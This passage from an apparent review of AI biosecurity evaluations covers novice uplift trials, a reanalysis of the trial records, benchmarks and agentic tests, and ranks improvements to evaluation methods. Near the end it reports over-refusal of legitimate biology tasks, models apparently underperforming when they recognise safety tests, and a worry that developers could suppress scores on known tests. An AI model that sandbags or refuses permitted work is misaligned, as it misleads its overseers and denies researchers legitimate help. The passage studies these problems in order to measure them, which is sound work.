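A smaller effect could still matter. Suppose that models doubled a novice's chance of completing the sequence, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The number of people needed in each group to detect this is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with models. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. With these rates, *n* = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.00436, or about 317 people per group. Active Site had roughly a quarter of that.

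Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can show that models help but not that they hinder. That lowers the required sample size to about 250 per group, still more than three times what they had. By their own calculation, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success but only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, so it would probably have found no significant difference even if models had doubled the odds.

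The low success rate caused most of this weakness. If 18.8% of the internet group had completed the sequence, as the researchers had planned for, about 86 people per group would have been enough to detect a doubling. Very hard tasks produce few successes, and even in a carefully run trial, a difference between two small counts is hard to distinguish from chance.

### Further along, but seldom finished

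After the main comparison gave a null result, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. The model uses the results of each task to inform the estimates for the others, and allows for some participants being better at everything. They estimated that AI models would make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the assumptions of the analysis hold. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

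The estimate of 1.42 times is the best single summary of what the trial suggests, but the researchers devised the analysis after seeing the main result, and the interval includes the possibility that models made novices slightly worse. It also applies to one task rather than a whole project. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A gain of 1.42 times on each task would compound to almost 2.9 times if success at the tasks were independent, but it was far from independent. Multiplying the internet group's three success rates predicts that about one of its 76 members would finish all three tasks, and five did, presumably because the same capable people kept succeeding.

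Partial progress favoured the model group more clearly. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached that stage. Many of these comparisons count the same people, because anyone who reaches a late stage has passed the earlier ones, so the result is weaker evidence than it sounds. But a separate analysis of how far people got also suggested a benefit on every task, with probabilities between 81% and 96%.

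The strongest result for a single task was in cell culture, where the model group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Its higher final success rate fell just short of significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025). Both P values come from one-sided tests that weren't corrected for testing several tasks, and selecting people by attendance means the 128 are no longer a purely random sample. A modest benefit in cell culture is likely, but these figures don't establish it.

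Between the second week and the eighth, participants in the model group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants in both groups rated YouTube above any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a demonstration than to learn from text.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between these results and the models' benchmark scores. Novices may lack the knowledge to notice a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question, while the experts who write benchmark questions do both without thinking. Novices may also be poor at drawing out what the models can do. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded an image, although several models could have examined a photograph of a failing experiment. But people who used the models more heavily did not do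 significantly better at cell culture, so more use alone is unlikely to close the gap.

A simpler possibility is also that the models were often wrong. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, described answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". In the cloning task, people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

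### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the written uplift study by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, reached a much more alarming result with models from the same period. The study gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background worked on the written questions for two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, typically did one long coding task each, either with models or with only the internet.

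Models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The paper describes this as making novices 4.16 times more accurate, which overstates it a little, because accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half.

Novices scored 5.1% on VCT without models and 27.7% with them, above the expert average of about 22%. With models, they also beat the experts on SecureBio's test about human pathogens, but not on its test of common laboratory methods. On most of the tests, the best model did better alone than novices did with its help. On the laboratory methods test, for example, the model scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. At least some of the novices must have had a better answer available than the one they submitted.

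This study found a large effect and Active Site did not. The difference in tasks explains this better than the age of the models, which can't be the reason because participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. In the written study, participants could copy a model's answer and be marked correct. In the laboratory, they also had to carry out the answer without a mistake, usually over several days.

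The choice of questions also widened the gap. VCT excludes questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, so people who had only the internet were bound to score close to zero, and any source of correct answers would look like a large improvement. Active Site chose tasks regardless of whether the internet could help, and more than half of its internet group succeeded at cell culture.

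A long virology exercise in the written study supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper on which the task was based, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. The model group scored 53.4% and the internet group 58.2%. The researchers had accidentally omitted part of the instructions, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that much of the models' help elsewhere came from supplying information the internet group had failed to find.

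Zhang and colleagues collected many answers, so an effect was much easier to detect than in the wet-lab trial, which had nine successes. But the answers to the written questions came from only ten people. Some of the study's participants also had experience of testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than an ordinary novice would.

Active Site turned off the safety classifiers, which could have given the laboratory participants more help than the public would have received. In the written study, however, 89.6% of the people with models gave no indication of trouble with the safeguards, so the classifiers may not have made much difference for models from mid-2025.

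### What the participants' records showed

When the laboratory results came out, some commentators took them as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier, while others thought the models had not been good enough. The published success rates fit both views. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes how the SecureBio and RAND team used participants' transcripts, laboratory notebooks and study records to distinguish between these explanations.

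They began with a part of the cloning task that involves no laboratory work. Participants had to work out on a computer which of the available materials would produce the required result and which method to use. Each choice has a right answer that anyone with the data can check, and a model with enough context should have been able to find it.

According to the original paper's coding, 60 of the 77 people in the model group requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 of the 56 went on to succeed at the task, so it looked as if the other 44 had known what to do but been unable to do it.

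The reanalysis found a flaw in that coding. Many participants had requested several items, only some of which were correct, and the paper had counted those participants as correct. Rodriguez and colleagues instead looked at what each person had used in their last attempt, according to their notebook.

| Model group, cloning task | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
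| Chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a method that could work | Not counted separately | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who could have succeeded | 21% | 41% |

In 27 of the 44 apparent failures at the bench, the participant started with a plan that could not have worked. The other 17 failed despite having a workable plan.

The 41% success rate probably overstates how well the whole group would have done at the bench, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in their lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge this by saying that the rate could be "as high as" 41%. The figure still gives a rough idea of how much correct plans could have mattered. If all 60 people who requested materials had received a correct plan, and 41% of them had carried it out, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That would be 32%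 of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group.

The team needed the transcripts to tell whether a model had recommended a wrong choice recorded in a notebook. In them, it found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem in the cloning task. The recoding also covers only the group with models, so it doesn't show how many people in the internet group made the same mistakes, which would help explain why the models made no difference. The original paper found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but that measure has the flaw revealed by the notebooks.

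#### How newer models compare

Rodriguez and colleagues report that mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They also found that the older models were much worse at handling the poorly written prompts that novices tend to write. They conclude that a new trial could find a larger effect.

That prediction is reasonable, but better advice may not lead to better results at the bench. A novice may misunderstand a correct answer, ignore it, or make a mistake later, and only a trial with new participants can show how often this happens. The comparison does show that the null result should not be applied to current models. The systems tested have since been replaced several times, and the newest of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, reached participants only in the trial's final weeks.

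Hong and colleagues had warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They expected newer models to appear, people to get better at using AI, and developers to build model-based tools that would make expert help easier to get.

#### Why the records mattered

To make this correction, someone had to compare the requests with the notebooks, and then the notebooks with the conversations. Nobody could have made it from the published paper, which reports how many people requested the right materials. That number was misleading because of a coding decision that the totals don't show. As recently as February 2026, METR listed searching hundreds of pages for places where models gave wrong advice among the unsolved problems of running such trials.

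Hong and colleagues publicly released their analysis code and statistical plan, but their list of available data does not include the transcripts. SecureBio and RAND presumably received those from Active Site. Staff from both organisations had helped with the original study, and Nelly Mak, who co-wrote the reanalysis, had commented on the original paper. This resembles the trusted network in the Frontier Model Forum's guide more than public disclosure. There are good reasons to restrict the transcripts, since they record months of private conversations about dual-use biology with models whose classifiers were off, but scientists without access to them can't check the recoding.

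Limited sharing was still enough to overturn a conclusion that had seemed to follow from the data. Readers can't reanalyze Anthropic's acquisition trial of Claude Opus 4 in the same way, since they don't even have the range of possible scores.

### Hands-on skill, judgement and equipment

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a working virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Sceptics argue that a novice with perfect written advice would still lack tacit knowledge and a laboratory.

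In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak say the first part of this argument lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to follow a long procedure reliably, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months by their estimate. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years to learn, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that the expert judgement needed for the hardest of these skills is a real barrier, but think that people who are reassured by novices' inexperience are mostly counting on novices to lack the easier ones.

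Active Site's trial provides some evidence for each side. Within eight weeks, 55% of the internet group managed cell culture with neither a teacher nor an AI model, though people often assume it depends on a mentor because it requires sterile technique and an eye for whether cells are healthy. This supports the estimate that basic skills take weeks to learn. However, at least four-fifths of each group failed at cloning and at virus production in the same period.

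According to the reanalysis, some of the failure in cloning came from poor planning rather than poor hands-on work. This weakens the sceptics' best evidence but doesn't eliminate it, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. The reanalysis also doesn't explain the failures in virus production, where success rates were about as low.

Jia and colleagues also note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, enter an international competition in engineering living systems each year. This shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. But most of these students had teachers, and colleagues to ask when something went wrong, so their success is weaker evidence about what someone could do alone.

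The written study has little bearing on the argument about hands-on skill, because its participants did no lab work. It is more relevant to judgement, because VCT tests the kind of troubleshooting that Jia and colleagues place near the difficult end of the range, and novices using models outscored experts on it.

Recent models still seem weak at some kinds of judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs that is unrelated to FutureHouse's similarly named test, tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. The agents received the evidence available at the time and had to say what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge,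 but a novice who depends on a model for direction would not know which hint to give. The scores are rough because there were only 20 tasks, with one attempt at each, and a laboratory's actual decision was not necessarily the only good one.

At the other extreme, the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial is evidence against that claim for typical novices, and the mistakes that RAND researchers later helped find in the transcripts weaken it further for the models of mid-2025. But the claim was about motivated people, who could spend far longer on the work than Active Site's volunteers did. The volunteers were paid by the hour, had 156 hours in total, and were not allowed to study the subject outside their sessions.

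None of these studies tests the sceptics' point about equipment. Active Site gave both groups a working laboratory and everything they needed, and Hong and colleagues state that the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up the facility. The success rates of 5% and 6% therefore apply to people who already have a laboratory and materials. Jia and colleagues note that amateurs use community laboratories and sometimes build their own, so access may be easier than it was. But other members of a community laboratory might ask what a newcomer is doing, and a hobbyist's bench falls far short of the facility in the trial. No public experiment has measured how much a model could help a hobbyist set up a facility like that.

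## Why the methods are still basic, and which improvements would be worth most

Active Site's trial was much closer to real laboratory work than any benchmark is, but even it could not show whether a model would help someone carry out an attack. Most other tests are even further from answering that question. Turner's (2026) review of the field, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, is mainly about this gap between what the tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. Six weaknesses explain much of the gap, and someone has at least begun to try a remedy for each.

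### Whether "basic" is still fair

Some people in the field would object to the word "basic", and work from 2026 supports them. Turner's *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) calls Active Site's trial and the written study by Zhang and colleagues the most rigorous attempts yet to assess AI biosecurity risk empirically.

Benchmarks have improved too. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real experiments, and asked nine models to make the same changes. Using real changes avoids the problem that Ho and Berg saw in ProtocolQA, which used invented errors. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% and the other models between 34.1% and 47.1%. Scores still had room for improvement when only the best of ten attempts was counted.

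SecureBio's tests now appear in model reports or risk frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and SecureBio says that in 2025 the field moved from one-off evaluations towards a mature ecosystem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of government institutes, issued its first joint guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026.

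These advances improve how people write and run tests, but the methods for drawing conclusions about risk from a score are still basic. SecureBio acknowledges in the same review that nobody knows how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk. The joint guidance covers only automated tests and leaves out uplift studies, agentic tests and the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still not know whether a score of 61% calls for stronger safeguards.

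### Safe stand-ins for dangerous work

"You can't test biology end to end," Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, said in a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times. Nobody can run a study in which someone builds a weapon, so evaluators use a proxy, a harmless task that calls for similar skills. A proxy is useful only if success at it predicts success at the dangerous task, and nobody can check that directly.

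Evaluators can check it indirectly by comparing harmless tasks with one another. Suppose a model helps novices grow yeast. The evaluators could add two other harmless tasks that experts think depend on the same skills. If the model helps about as much with those, evaluators can reasonably expect it to help with other such tasks too. If it doesn't, the yeast result is poor evidence about other tasks.

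Active Site's results are mixed on this point. People who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at others, which suggests that the tasks shared some skills, but how much the models helped varied from task to task, perhaps by chance. Other laboratories could add evidence, such as Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. If such groups agreed to include one common task, they could compare their proxies directly.

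Proxies for laboratory work also omit the non-biological parts of an attack, such as keeping the plan secret. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix this with an outline of bacterial threats that includes such steps and allows for attackers of different skill. The outline relies on past cases and deduction because, as far as the researchers know, nobody who writes these benchmarks has planned a biological attack.

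Adding a second or third harmless task to a planned trial costs far less than running another trial, though each participant then has less time per task. The main hazard is that an attacker could learn something from a proxy very close to the dangerous task, so its designers might have to keep it private. At present, anyone who dislikes a laboratory result can dismiss the task as unrepresentative. Validated proxies would help a developer decide how much weight to give the result.

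### Whether benchmark scores predict laboratory results

By mid-2025 the best models outscored most expert virologists on VCT, yet novices who used those models completed Active Site's core tasks no more often than novices without them. A developer therefore can't tell from a ten-point rise in a benchmark score how much more a beginner could do in a lab.

The obvious way to find out is to give several models the same benchmark, run a laboratory trial with each, and calculate the correlation between the benchmark scores and the trial results. This would take more trials than anyone is likely to pay for. If five models gave a correlation of 0.8, the standard 95% confidence interval would run from −0.28 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be zero. With 20 models and the same correlation, the interval would narrow to between 0.55 and 0.92. But according to Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head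 of AI research, a well-powered uplift study costs millions of dollars, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for developing a benchmark.

Götting suggests a cheaper method in SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. Vaccine researchers often measure an immune response that predicts protection, so they don't have to wait to see who falls ill. He proposes looking for similar "correlates of uplift", meaning benchmark tasks that predict where a model helps people in the laboratory. Researchers would match each step of a trial with a benchmark question about the same skill.

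Suppose a yeast trial has 20 steps and the model answers the matching question correctly for 12 of them. The table shows the share of novices who complete a typical step.

| Steps where the model's benchmark answer was | With the model | Internet only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (12 steps) | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Wrong (8 steps) | 30% | 28% | 2 points |

In this invented case, the benchmark predicts where the model helps. The internet group matters because some steps are easy for both people and models. Without it, the difference between 60% and 30% would make the benchmark look more predictive than it is.

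Rodriguez and colleagues have already done part of this work. They traced failures in the cloning task to the models' bad advice and found that newer models avoid some of those mistakes. The remaining step is to check whether a benchmark would have caught them. SecureBio has also tested some AI-written protocols in a laboratory, as Cai describes. Such tests show whether a plan works, and they don't require a novice participant.

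Matching by step would also correct a weakness of average scores. Ackerman and colleagues point out that a model could answer only 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly, yet those answers could together give fairly complete instructions for one task. The overall score would look reassuring, but grouping scores by task would reveal the problem.

Because Active Site's transcripts already exist, a first attempt would mainly need computing and expert marking. The transcripts are sensitive, so the work would have to stay inside a trusted network, which could still publish how well each kind of question predicted success. However, replaying old questions to a new model can't recreate the whole conversation, because a better answer would have changed what the novice asked next. Götting also warns that usefulness may jump suddenly once models pass some unknown level, as happened with coding agents,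 so researchers would still need occasional new trials to check that the questions still predict success.

If the link does hold, a developer could use a benchmark before release to estimate how much a new model would help a novice. Without such a link, the developer has to guess or wait for a trial that may finish after the model is obsolete.

### Harder tests with tools

As models saturate the older benchmarks, evaluators are turning to agentic tests. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), examined whether seven models could use specialised biological software, such as programs that design proteins. It usually takes an expert to choose, set up and correct this software. An agent that could do this might replace the expert for someone who knows some biology but has never used the programs.

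The first part of the study tested whether agents could choose a suitable program. It had 61 questions, each in an open-ended form and a multiple-choice form with 53 options. Many models scored about 80% when a question named a function, but many scores fell to between 30% and 70% when it described a project and the agent had to work out which function was needed. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered almost everything also did noticeably worse.

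In the second part, agents had to run two programs themselves, with ten attempts under each set of conditions. Lee and colleagues graded whether the agent ran the right code on the right data. They did not test whether any resulting design would work, and they made nothing in a laboratory. The agents usually took a sensible approach, and many models often succeeded. However, single mistakes, such as submitting a protein sequence of the wrong length, kept most models from succeeding every time. More biological detail in the instructions did not reliably help.

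The tasks included one on a harmless fluorescent protein and one on a viral protein. The data for the fluorescent protein were simpler and in one place, while those for the viral protein were spread across two databases, and all the models had some trouble combining them. Success with the harmless protein was therefore an imperfect guide to success with the viral one, and other proxies may have the same weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused the viral task or ran into content filters, so how well they would have done is unknown.

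SecureBio reached a similar conclusion with its own agentic test, ABLE, in which agents used protein design tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a long task. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* introduces another test, which includes writing code for a laboratory robot.

Agentic tests can saturate too. The best open-weight models did about as well as the closed ones on the fluorescent protein task, but Lee and colleagues caution that it was too easy to reveal a gap. A harder version could require an agent to use several programs in sequence and discard its own bad designs. If the target were a fluorescent protein, a laboratory could check the result by seeing whether it glows. Using the same pipeline on a pathogen would itself be hazardous, so evaluators should make the test harder by adding steps rather than by choosing a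 more dangerous target.

Final scores can also mislead. In the RAND study, xAI's Grok often abandoned the design task because it wrongly assumed that its computer was too weak. A user could have corrected it with one sentence, but someone who saw only the score might conclude that it couldn't do the biology. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues more generally for reading agents' transcripts, and warns that small changes to prompts or computing budgets can reverse a result. Reading transcripts takes expert time, which adds to the cost of building the software environment and running long attempts.

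The results would be most useful for the higher thresholds, OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2, because a high quiz score is poor evidence that a model can substitute for scarce experts.

### One set of tests for every model

Developers mostly run their own tests, so nobody can tell whether a model that one company judged safe would have crossed another company's threshold. Running one set of tests on every model would fix this. SecureBio's dashboard already does this for its own benchmarks, but no developer has to take part or act on the scores.

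A government institute such as CAISI could run an official version. CAISI has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not listed, but CAISI could download their open-weight models without asking.

Using the same elicitation for every model is difficult because identical prompts could favour whichever model they happen to suit. NAAIMES advises evaluators always to mark answers in the same way, but notes that a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what that model can do. It would be fairer to standardise the effort by giving each model the same tools, number of attempts and hours of expert prompting.

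Suppose model A scores 50% with a standard prompt and 62% after 20 hours of work, while model B scores 55% and 57%. B looks more capable at first, but A is more useful to a determined user. An evaluator should publish both scores and use the second to judge how dangerous the model is.

A common set of questions need not be long. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyzes answers from 192 models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. It found that 1% to 3% of the questions, or roughly 50 to 150, were enough to predict a model's performance. Those benchmarks were not specifically about biology, and a prediction based on past models may fail for a model with unusual strengths. A short set would suit a first screening, followed by longer tests for any model that scored well.

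The main danger is that a developer could learn to manipulate its score. Götting worries that a company might suppress performance on a known test while the underlying ability kept growing. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars as a precedent. Holdout sets would help, as would replacing some questions each year. These protections matter most for a short set, because a developer could train against 100 questions more easily than 5,000.

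### Deciding in advance what a result would change

Developers usually explain what scores mean after seeing them. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to establish before testing what decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. If every possible result would lead to the same action, there is little reason to run the test.

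A developer could write a rule like this before testing a model:

- If the model scores below 30% on both a troubleshooting test and an agentic test, after a stated amount of elicitation, it needs no new safeguards.
- If it scores above 60% on either, the stronger safeguards apply.
- With any other result, the stronger safeguards apply until an uplift study is complete.

These numbers are only illustrations. Such a rule would have settled in advance how to treat the mixed results for GPT-6.2 Astra. It would also let outsiders find mistakes early. If Anthropic had published its fivefold threshold and scoring scale before its acquisition trial, a reader could have asked what would happen if the internet group scored more than 20%.

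Medical and social scientists already work this way. Active Site did too, so it had to explain why it later relaxed one of its success criteria.

Nobody knows the right thresholds, whether developers set them before or after seeing the results, but a threshold published in advance is easier to examine. If usefulness jumps at some unknown level of ability, a fixed threshold could be badly wrong, and the developer can then revise it and give its reasons. Critics could also object before release if a company chose a threshold so high that no model would reach it.

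Writing the rule takes some staff time but no new experiments. A threshold contains no biological instructions, although a very specific one could reveal which subject worries the developer most. In that case, the developer could give the rule to a government institute and publish the date it did so.

### Refusals and test recognition

A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 legitimate research tasks. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point.

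Refusals depend on more than the model. RefusalBench, a study discussed in *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (Turner, 2026), gave 19 models the same 141 prompts and found refusal rates between 0.1% and 94.6%. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's service carried the same reason code, which suggests that a filter produced them rather than the model itself. The company behind the study sells AI tools for biology, so it has an interest in showing that models refuse too much, though Turner thinks the design is hard to dismiss. In a smaller weekend project, one open-weight model refused 65 of 75 prompts in the usual chat format and none without it.

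Leaving refused questions out of the score only partly corrects for refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that when overcautious models refused permitted questions, those questions were mostly close to dangerous knowledge. If the same is true of capability tests, leaving out refused questions removes the ones that matter most. The better check is to test a version of the model without safeguards, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Where that isn't possible, evaluators should report how many questions the model refused and on which subjects.

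A model that recognizes a test and holds back is harder to detect, because it still gives an answer. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 pointed to evidence that some models had begun to underperform in safety tests, according to *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Lee and colleagues list among their study's limitations that the test environment contained clues that it was a test, and Götting considers the problem unsolved.

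The easiest check is to search the transcripts for remarks about being tested and compare the scores of answers with and without them. UK AISI reported in February 2026 that the government institutes recommend transcript analysis even when resources are limited. But the comparison can mislead, because these remarks may be most common on strange or difficult questions, where the model would score lower anyway.

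A randomised comparison avoids this problem. Evaluators write each task in two versions, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like ordinary work, and assign attempts to them at random. By the formula used earlier for the wet-lab trial, detecting a fall from 60% to 55% takes about 1,500 attempts in each version, which is far too many for human volunteers but practical for a short automated test. If the scores differ, the appearance of the test has affected them. Similar scores are weaker evidence that it has no effect, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests, or neither.

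Full transcripts may contain dangerous answers, but a developer can safely publish counts of how often the model refused or mentioned being tested. Those counts would help readers decide how far to trust a flat or falling score. For example, readers could have used them to test thezvi's suspicion about GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Which improvements to make first

This ranking favours remedies that would improve many decisions at low cost and with little hazard.

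| Rank | Improvement | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State in advance what results would change the decision | Better reporting |
| 2 | Report refusals and signs of test recognition | Better reporting |
| 3 | Check benchmarks against laboratory results | New experiments, starting with existing records |
| 4 | Run a common test set on every model | New tests and access agreements |
| 5 | Compare safe proxies with one another | New laboratory experiments |
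| 6 | Build harder agentic tests | New tests |

Decision rules come first because they would make every existing test more useful, and a developer could adopt them for its next release. Counts of refusals and remarks about testing come second because a reassuring score means little without them, and a developer can get the counts from tests it has already run.

Establishing how benchmark scores relate to laboratory results is the most valuable improvement that needs new experiments. The leading models already outscore experts on several written tests, so evaluators learn little from a still higher score unless they know what it implies for laboratory work. A reliable link would also help them interpret years of past scores.

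A common test set ranks just below it, because without that improvement companies would be making precise comparisons of results that nobody can interpret. Someone who thinks the greatest danger is a careless developer could reasonably reverse the two, because a common set would expose a company that tests badly. Work on a common set could also begin sooner, and it would be a convenient place to run the randomised check for test recognition.

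Comparing proxies ranks fifth because it depends on laboratory trials that are rare and slow. Harder agentic tests come last only because many groups are already building them. SecureBio, RAND and OpenAI have all produced some recently, so one more would probably add less than a first serious attempt at any of the other improvements. Work by Ellison and colleagues also suggests that existing benchmarks contain enough hard questions to separate the best models for now.

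### The case for spending on safeguards instead

Some researchers doubt that finer measurement should take priority. Brent and McKelvey wrote in 2025 that better benchmarks might reduce the risk, but that avoiding a catastrophe may still require broader interventions.

A simple calculation shows the strength of this view. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous without safeguards, *L* the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model without them, and *C* the cost of putting safeguards on a harmless one. Safeguards are worth having if

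*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is 50 times *C*, safeguards are justified whenever *p* exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Even a well-designed study that raised the estimate of *p* from 30% to 50% would not change the decision to use them. The developer would do better to spend the money on stronger filters or on removing dangerous material from training data, for which SecureBio already supplies datasets and lists of topics.

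This argument is strong for flagship models that developers run on their own servers, and OpenAI and Anthropic already put safeguards on theirs. It is weaker for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards. The developer may instead have to decide whether to release the model at all. Withholding a harmless model loses much more than filtering it, so *C* is larger and the value of *p* matters again.

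Measurement also helps developers decide how strict their safeguards should be. Refusing up to 74% of legitimate tasks hinders biologists, and a developer that knows where its model helps an attacker can block fewer legitimate tasks. Developers also have to test whether the safeguards work, as SecureBio showed when it found the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) raised the opposite doubt, asking whether the evidence justified the attention that biological risk from AI receives. They called for research that targets the risk more precisely and produces more valid findings. If benchmark gains had little connection with laboratory success, some spending on safeguards would also be hard to justify.

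The first two improvements in the ranking cost so little that funding them leaves almost as much money for safeguards. Developers and funders face a difficult choice only between paying for another multimillion-dollar wet-lab trial and spending the same amount on filters. A new trial is worth the money if its sponsors can say beforehand which result would lead them to change the safeguards.
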